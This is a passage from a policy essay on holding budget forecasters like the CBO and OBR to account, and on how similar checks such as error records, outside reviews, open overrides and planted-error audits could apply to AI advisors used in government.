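| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO: deficit in 2023 | $1.0tn | About $2.0tn | 3.9% |
| CBO: deficit in 2025, from June 2024 | $2.0tn | $1.8tn | 0.7% |
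| OBR: borrowing in 2024-25, from March 2023 | £85bn | £152bn | 2.0% |
| OBR: borrowing in 2024-25, from March 2024 | £87bn | £152bn | 2.0% |

CBO (2023) acknowledged that its error for 2023 was more than three and a half times the average of 1.1% of GDP. Its error for 2025 was smaller than average, partly because it underestimated both revenue (by $334bn) and spending (by $121bn), and these mistakes offset each other (CBO, 2026).

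New tariffs explain much of the revenue error. The CBO assumes that current policy will continue, so it expected $76bn from customs duties, and the government collected $195bn. Without customs duties, the deficit error falls from $214bn to $95bn. The CBO published both figures but kept the larger one in its main results.

These figures can't show which office forecasts better, because the CBO adjusts its projections for laws passed later, while the OBR's figures here include the effects of later policy. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes part of its £65bn error from March 2024 to spending increases that the government announced that autumn. Chote told MPs that the OBR's tendency to underpredict borrowing is "a feature and not a bug". The OBR has to base its forecasts on current policy, and governments then decide to spend more.

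A fairly accurate total can also hide large errors. The OBR's main scenario from July 2020 put borrowing in 2024-25 at £116bn, which was closer to the result than either of the later forecasts. But, as the OBR itself pointed out, spending was £216bn higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180bn higher.

The CBO's annual reviews have a related weakness, because they examine totals and don't grade each bill's cost estimate. If the CBO underestimates one programme by $20bn and overestimates another by the same amount, the total is still right. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a report by OpenTheBooks, which campaigns for transparency in public spending, calls the CBO's routine forecasts generally reliable but argues that its scores for expensive landmark laws, including the Affordable Care Act, were "far off the mark". Those scores deserve separate checks because they are the most likely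 to change a major bill.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has made some improvements as a result of publishing its forecast errors. After the energy crisis of 2022, it found that the knock-on effect of energy prices on other prices was about half the size of the direct effect. It had assumed a quarter. If higher energy prices directly add 4 percentage points to inflation, the knock-on effect adds about 2 more points instead of 1. The OBR has since changed its models.

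The OBR's optimism about growth has been harder to correct. It acknowledged the problem in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), but was still cutting its productivity assumption two years later.

### An error record for AI

Metaculus and ForecastBench already publish scores for AI forecasts once the outcomes are known. But a department needs to know how well its own tool answers the questions its staff ask, and regularly publishing scores for those answers is still a proposal.

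Suppose a tool gives each of 200 unrelated events a 70% chance. If those probabilities are right, about 140 should happen, and the total would rarely fall below 127. If only 120 happened, that would be good evidence of overconfidence. With only ten such forecasts, five successes would be weak evidence of it. Scoring therefore works better for a tool that makes many routine forecasts than for one ministers consult on a few large decisions.

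The score also applies only to the version of the model that made the forecasts. Major AI companies let developers select a dated version, which normally stays available until the company retires it. A department can keep a downloadable model for longer. It could therefore stick to one version now, and record that version with the instructions and sources behind each forecast. A general duty to keep and publish such records for every forecast is still only a proposal.

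If a department replaces its model every year but mostly asks about outcomes three years away, it will retire every model before it can score those forecasts, so the published record will always describe an older model. Testing the new model on the old questions doesn't solve this, because its training data may include the answers.

### A rival that became dominant

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) ended the White House budget office's monopoly on budget figures and helped restrain its claims. But Joyce writes that the CBO then replaced the White House office as the main source of credible budget information.

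The CBO's different role is a more likely explanation for this than the accuracy of its economic forecasts. CBO (2015) found that its forecasts, the administration's and an average of private ones had been about equally accurate. In Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, a former CBO director who had also worked in the White House describes the president's budget office as an advocate for the president's agenda. The CBO's job is to inform Congress.

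A rival estimate restrains an administration only if the administration minds being contradicted. In 2025 the White House budget office projected growth of about 3% a year over the next few years, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected about 1.8% a year after 2026, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* by the budget research group CRFB. If that difference lasted five years, the economy in the White House forecast would be about 6% larger, and 6% of federal revenue at its 2025 level is about $315bn a year. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* also found the administration's forecast well above that of the typical professional forecaster. The disagreement was public, but it did not make the White House lower its forecast to match.

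Rivals can make the same mistake, so comparing forecasts may not reveal it. A year ahead, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expected British borrowing in 2024-25 to be 3.0% of GDP, and the average outside forecast was 3.4%. The result was 5.2%. A comparison would have been more useful for inflation in 2024. Two years ahead, the OBR predicted 0.9% and outside forecasters predicted 2.4%. The result was 2.5%. The OBR notes that the forecasters may have used different energy prices, but the gap was still a good reason to ask about the OBR's assumptions.

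Officials can already consult AI systems from different developers, though agreement between them is less reassuring because their errors are correlated. Keeping a second system in use may be harder once another has a better record. A department that always switches to the most accurate system will end up with a single adviser, much as Congress did.

One proposal is to require that two separately developed systems answer every important question and that both results be published. This would be far cheaper than a second CBO, since the AI forecast about colds cost $8. The department would also need someone to investigate large disagreements, because averaging the two figures would hide them.

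### Reviews by outsiders

Rigby (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Office for Budget Responsibility* that the OBR's non-executive members must commission an outside review at least once every five years. They chose Laura van Geest, former head of the CPB, to lead the third review, which was published in February 2025.

According to the OBR, the review concluded that the office had emerged stronger from a series of economic shocks. The review made 11 recommendations, covering independence, the office's models and data, and communication. The OBR reports that it has carried out those on independence and is working on the rest.

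Van Geest later told MPs that the people her team interviewed had described the OBR as impartial, at least in private. Her team also worried that urgent work was displacing work on maintaining the OBR's models. Such neglect is easier to find through a review than from a record of forecast errors, because a neglected model may produce reasonable forecasts for years before it fails.

But a review can miss faults outside its main concerns. Nine months after this review, a website fault released the Budget report early, and the OBR's chair resigned. Reviewers from the same profession as the office's forecasters may also share their assumptions about what a good forecast should include.

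An outside review of an AI advisor should include tests for political slant. Researchers already run such tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of their own models. A legal requirement to have each government forecasting tool independently tested at regular intervals is only a proposal.

A simple test is to change the party named in a question and see whether the forecast changes. AlgorithmWatch did something similar when it credited the same argument about nuclear power to different organisations. But a tool could pass this test and still favour one side's policies. For example, it might overestimate the cost of new public services by 10% on average and underestimate the cost of tax cuts by 10%, whichever party proposed them. To detect this, testers would need to compare its past estimates with actual costs, separately for each type of policy.

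Reviewers of AI advisors would also need access to the systems they review. The Treasury Committee notes that the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal right to government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations from the people who hold it. Someone testing a commercial AI model from outside can usually only send it questions and study the answers. A government could make deeper access a condition of its contracts.

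### Appointments and public questions

The Treasury Committee's veto over the OBR's leaders covers dismissals as well as appointments. George Osborne said he included the veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt" about the office's independence. In the US, the leaders of Congress appoint the CBO's director after hearing from the budget committees, and either chamber can vote to remove the director. Joyce credits the budget committees with choosing directors responsibly.

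Public questioning can reveal weaknesses that a short official answer omits. HM Treasury once told Parliament that the OBR's growth and borrowing forecasts had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. In February 2026, Richard Hughes, the former OBR chair, told MPs that this was true of the first three years of a forecast, but the OBR had been "wider of the mark" in the fourth and fifth.

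Hughes said that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had overestimated productivity and had faced unusually large shocks. Government departments had also repeatedly spent more than they planned. The OBR now has a legal right to use its own figure when it thinks a department's spending plans are unrealistic.

A chatbot's explanations are unreliable, so a committee can't question it in the same way, and a person has to answer for the tool. Some posts that could do this already exist. The April 2025 White House memo that set the "principal basis" test also requires federal agencies to have a chief AI officer, and Britain's standard for publishing details of government algorithms includes a question about who is responsible for each tool.

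These rules don't require anyone to explain a tool's forecasting record to legislators. A proposed stronger version would require a named official to appear in public, defend the choice of system, and say what changed after the system made serious mistakes. Without the system's scores and version records, that official could say little more than that the vendor had supplied the answer.

### How Hungary removed its forecaster

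Hungary's parliament created an independent fiscal council in 2008, after years of large deficits. Its three members had single nine-year terms and a professional staff. George Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund official, chaired the council. On paper, the members had strong protection from the government.

Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds parliamentary majority in Hungary's 2010 election. The country's fiscal council criticised his government's budget plans, including their lack of transparency. Parliament then removed almost all the council's funding and ended its members' terms, and its staff lost their jobs. The council that replaced it consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the president, and it had no comparable staff.

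Hungary's new constitution of 2012 gave this replacement council the power to withhold consent from a budget. The council therefore gained formal authority after losing the staff who had made its advice useful. Chote told MPs that only one of the 55 fiscal councils can stall a budget, but he did not name it.

Van Geest thinks a government is more likely to weaken a forecaster by underfunding it than by firing its head, because a dismissal is so visible. An office with too little money does worse work and gradually loses its reputation. Her review recommended that the chancellor at least tell the Treasury Committee about any major cut to the OBR's budget.

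The Resolution Foundation told the Treasury Committee that the Office for Budget Responsibility has to negotiate its funding from within the Treasury's allocation. The Treasury therefore helps decide how much the office can spend on checking the Treasury's plans. The foundation wants the office to have a separate budget, ideally set by Parliament.

Publishing corrections can also expose an office to retaliation. In August 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after it reported weak job growth and large downward revisions for the two previous months. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Budget forecasters face a similar risk, because a government can present an honest correction as evidence of bias.

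### Answerable but independent

Anyone with the power to punish forecasters for bad work could also punish them for unwelcome results. Suppose a finance minister may dismiss the head of a budget office whenever its deficit forecast is wrong by more than 1% of GDP. The US Congressional Budget Office's average error is 1.1%, so even a competent forecaster would sometimes exceed this limit. The minister could overlook errors that made the government look good and dismiss the forecaster after one that didn't.

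The British system reduces this danger by dividing power over the OBR. The chancellor nominates its leaders, MPs question them and can block their dismissal, and an outside reviewer examines their methods. The forecasters must explain their assumptions, but no single minister should be able to fire them for reaching an inconvenient conclusion. The Treasury's control over the OBR's funding is a weak point.

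A ministry with an AI advisor may hold all these powers itself. It can choose the vendor, write the system's instructions, judge the system's performance and replace it. Suppose a housing ministry's tool gives a 40% chance of meeting a building target. Staff tell it to assume that all planned reforms succeed, and the figure rises to 65%. That assumption might be reasonable for some purposes, but the public would need to know about it. The ministry got the higher figure without dismissing an expert, who might then have objected.

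Political tests can also put pressure on vendors. In July 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order called for contracts to make the vendor pay for removing a system if the agency ended the contract over a breach of those terms. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to satisfy whoever decides what counts as neutral, even if that is the customer whose policies the model assesses.

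It would be safer for an audit office that answers to the legislature to run the tests. The ministry would publish every change to the model or its instructions, along with the old and new systems' answers to the same set of questions. In the housing example, outsiders could then see that the higher figure came from a new assumption, not new evidence. The office would need secure funding and access to the system. A government with a large enough majority could still abolish it, as Hungary's government did with its fiscal council.

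## Checks on the use of advice

Even a forecaster whose work passes every audit can end up controlling decisions if the people it advises always follow its figures. Some checks therefore act on the decision-makers, either by making advice easier to overrule or by making them think before they accept it.

### Overruling an estimate in the open

In 2025 Senate Republicans wanted to make the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains that extending them would add about $4 trillion to deficits over ten years against a current-law baseline, which assumes that temporary provisions end on schedule. Against a current-policy baseline, which assumes that they continue, the extension would appear to cost nothing.

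Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, chose a current-policy baseline for taxes. He relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which bases the figures for enforcing budget rules on the Budget Committee's estimates. Congress added the section in 1990 and rewrote it in 1997 to clarify the committee's authority, according to Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974*. The CBO therefore had no formal right to decide which baseline the Senate used, and it published estimates using both current policy and current law.

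| | Against current law | Against Graham's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, late June: ten-year deficits | Up about $3.3tn | Down $508bn |
| Its tax section alone | Up nearly $3.5tn | Down $0.3tn |
| Does the tax section raise deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |
| Final law: ten-year deficits | Up $3.4tn | Down $366bn |

Press accounts disagreed about whether the $508bn was a cost or a saving. Dillard (2025), in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says*, described it as a cost, while Reason reported a saving of $521bn. The table from the Congressional Budget Office (2025) shows that it was a saving. The table marks decreases with a minus sign and gives the net effect on the deficit as −$507.6bn, because spending falls by $1,336bn and revenue by only $829bn. Reason's figure comes from the same table but excludes Social Security's trust funds and the Postal Service.

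The two estimates of the same bill differ by about $3.8 trillion because Graham's baseline already included the extension of 26 provisions of the 2017 law.

That choice decided whether the bill could pass by simple majority. The tax section could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and nothing in later years. The section met both limits when measured against Graham's baseline, but *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025), a Congressional Budget Office letter to Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, confirmed that it would break both when measured against current law.

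John Thune, the Republican majority leader, raised both objections himself, which let the presiding officer reject them on the record. Democrats appealed each time and lost 53 to 47 (Congressional Record, 2025). They needed 60 votes to win.

Republicans argued that keeping tax rates where they are is not a new cost. Mike Crapo, chair of the committee responsible for taxes, said that Congress had adopted the baseline in its budget resolution and that the CBO had scored the bill against it. Graham cited earlier chairmen who had adjusted baselines, and Thune said the Obama administration had used current policy as the baseline when it extended earlier tax cuts. The argument has some force, because the CBO's own rules assume that many large spending programmes will continue past their expiry dates.

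Merkley replied that no chairman had ever used this power to create such a baseline for a reconciliation bill, and that the estimate for Obama's extension had used current law. Some Republicans also objected. Jodey Arrington, who chaired the House Budget Committee, said the Senate's approach "sets a dangerous precedent", according to Thomson Reuters' *One tax reform hurdle to watch*.

The best argument against the switch is that Congress could pass a tax cut in two steps, and the cost of the second step would never count against any limit. Suppose a tax cut costs $100bn a year. Congress first passes it for eight years, at an estimated cost of $800bn. Congress then makes it permanent, and the estimated cost from the ninth year onwards is zero because it is measured against a current-policy baseline. Republicans had given many of the 2017 cuts expiry dates so that they would comply with the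 limit on later deficits.

The switch was an exercise of democratic control over an adviser, but it also evaded a rule. An elected majority used a power that the law gave its committee, in public, with both estimates available to voters. But Graham did not need to dispute the CBO's forecast or persuade the Senate to accept a larger deficit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that senators can waive the rule, acknowledging a violation but allowing it. A waiver takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Changing the baseline let them avoid holding that vote and acknowledging a violation.

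The White House (2026) later rejected the baseline required by a separate pay-as-you-go law and said the "true" effect of the tax law was to save $1.4 trillion, almost four times what the CBO had found even when it measured against current policy.

An official can keep changing an AI advisor's assumptions until it approves her plan. If she overrode the advice openly, she would keep the original answer on file and record why she rejected it.

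### Separating the forecast from the verdict

The Dutch, unlike the British, leave the verdict on a budget to a separate body, the Council of State. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that if the spending ceiling is 200 and the CPB forecasts 202, the council can call the excess inappropriate or say that it understands the reason.

This lets the government defend an excess without attacking the forecast, and spares the forecaster from announcing that the government has failed. But other features of the Dutch system may matter as much. The ceiling applies to spending, which is easier to predict than a deficit, and the government lets tax revenue rise and fall with the economy. A recession that cuts revenue therefore doesn't require immediate spending cuts.

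The CPB's figures still strongly influence the Dutch government. The government makes its own budget forecast, but van Geest said the two forecasts never differ on whether there is room left in the budget. The CPB can also reject the figures in official plans. When the government set aside money for a rapid increase in defence spending, the CPB used a lower figure, explaining that it did not expect the government to be able to hire people and buy equipment fast enough.

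Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a similar separation for AI. Dixon distinguishes the evidence an AI system provides, the action it recommends and the confidence it reports. The organisation then decides how much weight to give the recommendation:

final figure = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the congruence parameter in Aghion and Tirole's model. The reference comes from a method the organisation has validated independently. Suppose an AI advisor recommends budgeting for 12,000 grant applications and the department's usual method suggests 8,000. With a weight of 0.25, the department budgets for 9,000. The weight can rise if the advisor builds up a good record, but not just because it sounds confident. At a weight of 0.75, the department would budget for 11,000.

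In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the weight did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly moved back towards the reference did better. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but no officials took part, so the results don't show whether people would follow the weights.

The method requires a reference forecast that doesn't depend on the AI, and a department may have stopped producing one. It also works only for quantities, since nobody can average two summaries of a consultation. But setting a weight also helps by turning some of the tool's de facto authority into explicit delegation, which outsiders can see and question.

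### Fewer tests and wider margins

After the benefit cuts of March 2025, Reeves reduced how often the OBR would test her budget. According to Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025), James Murray told the Commons that the spring forecast would no longer include an assessment against the fiscal rules and that the government would not change fiscal policy in response to the forecast. Reeves had also raised her headroom to £21.7bn.

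Testing once a year stops a temporary change from forcing a permanent decision. If headroom falls by £12bn in spring and recovers by £10bn before autumn, a government tested twice a year might cut benefits in March for a problem that has nearly gone by October. The drawback of annual testing is a slower response when the deterioration lasts.

The first spring under the new arrangement was a weak test of it, because headroom rose slightly and nobody needed to find savings. The OBR also still published its forecast, so journalists could calculate the headroom themselves. Tom Josephs of the OBR told the Treasury Committee that not having a policy event gave the OBR more space to cover the wider health of the public finances, including international comparisons. He added that war in the Middle East overshadowed this work.

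The larger margin has a better record. It let Healey absorb a worse forecast in October 2026 without raising broad-based taxes, though money held in reserve can't be spent on something else.

A department could treat an AI advisor's forecasts the same way. Suppose it funds a training scheme only while the advisor forecasts at least a 50% chance of success, and the monthly forecasts are 52%, 49% and 51%. Acting on each one would mean stopping and restarting the scheme over changes that may be noise. The department could instead review the scheme once a year and stop it only if the forecast is below 40%. It would need an exception for a sudden fall, such as to 20%, or it might fund a failing scheme for months.

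### Ranges instead of one number

Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that the OBR is a leader in presenting uncertainty. Yet chancellors and journalists still concentrate on its central forecast, because that forecast determines whether the government is judged to meet its fiscal rule. Publishing a range has little effect if the decision still depends on one number within it.

Elmendorf suggested writing the uncertainty into the rule, so that a target of £100 becomes £100 plus or minus 5%. A forecast of £103 would then require no action. But the edge of the band could become the new target. Elmendorf partly conceded this when he said that people will always try to get close to a rule without breaking it. Replacing figures with colours or symbols has the same problem, as van Geest argued from the Dutch experience with arrows.

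Admitting uncertainty may damage forecasters' credibility less than they might fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that communicating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed it in words instead of a numerical range (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020).

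Chatbots can reduce people's reliance on them by expressing uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people, some of them using an AI search tool, answer medical questions. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

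*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, found that people who saw an AI's confidence score relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their decisions did not become more accurate overall. A warning that the AI may be wrong improves a decision only if the person knows something the AI doesn't.

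### Judging before seeing the advice

An official who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

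These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, though they may need the check less.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found less encouraging results among specialists in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, which removes one common objection to it.

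Judging a case before seeing a tool's advice can lead officials to reject good advice as well as bad, which can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a tool is right in 190 cases out of 200, and an official normally accepts all of the right answers and six of the ten wrong ones. If judging first leads her to accept only three of the wrong answers, it prevents three mistakes. If it also leads her to reject 2% of the right answers, she makes about four new ones. The more accurate the tool, the fewer mistakes indiscriminate resistance prevents and the more it causes. Judging first is easier to justify where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, or where staff need to keep their skills.

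### A second opinion

Showing people another opinion has a similar drawback. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when a second opinion always appeared beside it, but they also rejected more of the right advice. This happened whether they thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without this drawback, but that depends on people recognising when they need help.

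Adding a second person to the task may not reduce errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulation. Crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Each crew member may have relied on the other to check, like officials who share a sign-off. A second official is more likely to help if she works separately and doesn't see the first official's answer.

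### Asking for reasons

A department can ask either the AI or the official to give reasons, and the effects differ. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations from the AI. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and people and the AI together were no more accurate than when the AI showed only its confidence.

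Asking people to justify themselves has a better record. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, didn't have this benefit. A manager who mainly asks officials why they are behind schedule should therefore not expect them to check advice more.

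Many organisations would naturally ask for reasons only when an official departs from the advice, since departures look unusual. This can increase deference. Suppose a correct decision is worth an hour of an official's effort to her, and she must spend 30 minutes justifying any override. If she believes the tool is wrong with probability p, overriding it raises her chance of being right by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. She will override only if:

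(2p − 1) × 60 minutes > 30 minutes

This means she will override only when p is above 75%. She will accept advice she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong, and the file will show no disagreement. If she also had to spend 30 minutes justifying an acceptance, the two time requirements would cancel out and she would override whenever p was above 50%.

Writing reasons for all 2,000 cases would take officials 1,000 hours, at 30 minutes per case. The department could instead pick a tenth of cases at random after they are decided and ask for reasons whether the official followed or rejected the advice, which would take about 100 hours. Officials might still paste in standard phrases, so somebody would have to read the answers.

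A one-sided rule can make sense if a tool is much more accurate than the officials using it and most of their overrides are mistakes. But the department has to know this is true, and it can't find out by examining overrides alone. It also needs to know how often officials accepted advice they should have rejected.

### Logs of AI use

A useful log would record the official's first judgment, the advice and the final decision. Suppose two officials each handle 1,000 cases and their final decisions agree with the tool in 950. The first official had already reached the tool's answer in 940 of those cases and changed her mind in ten, while the second had already reached it in 700 and changed her mind in 250. The tool has far more influence over the second official, even though their agreement rates are identical.

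The log doesn't show whether she was right to change her mind. A specialist who hasn't seen the advice could check this by reviewing a sample of the 250 cases. If the specialist mostly agrees with the tool, she is learning from it, but if the specialist mostly agrees with her first answers, she is giving up good judgments.

Simpler records, such as how long a page stayed open or whether anyone clicked on a source, are cheaper but easier to misread. An experienced official may check a case in a minute, while an inattentive one may leave the page open without reading it. Logs also miss chatbot use outside official systems. If supervisors use the logs to punish staff for departing from the advice, staff will have another reason to accept it or to consult a chatbot elsewhere. The department could reduce this risk by examining acceptances as closely as overrides and giving the records to an auditor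 instead of line managers.

### Audits with planted errors

Airports already test whether people notice what a machine shows them. Software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the image was a test. This measures detection directly because airport staff know what the screener should have found.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) applied the same idea to AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

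A benefits office could plant 20 wrong recommendations among 2,000 cases and intercept them before any letter goes out. If officials caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Regular audits of this kind for government AI advisors are still a proposal.

Planted errors may also improve checking, because people are bad at finding things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for target objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As an AI advisor improves, its remaining mistakes become rarer and probably harder to catch. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) that people who had experienced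 automation failures in training checked more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

The audit's value depends on how closely its planted errors resemble the mistakes that matter. An objection missing from a summary is a better test than an obviously wrong date of birth, which will produce a high detection rate and false reassurance. Designers should base the planted errors on faults that reviewers have found in real work. They should also limit the number, since each one takes staff time and too many would teach officials to distrust good advice.

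Planting errors to see whether officials notice them suits routine cases much better than major policy decisions. A finance ministry could hardly put a false forecast in a chancellor's Budget papers. It could run an exercise with altered papers from an old Budget, but officials who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do before a real deadline.
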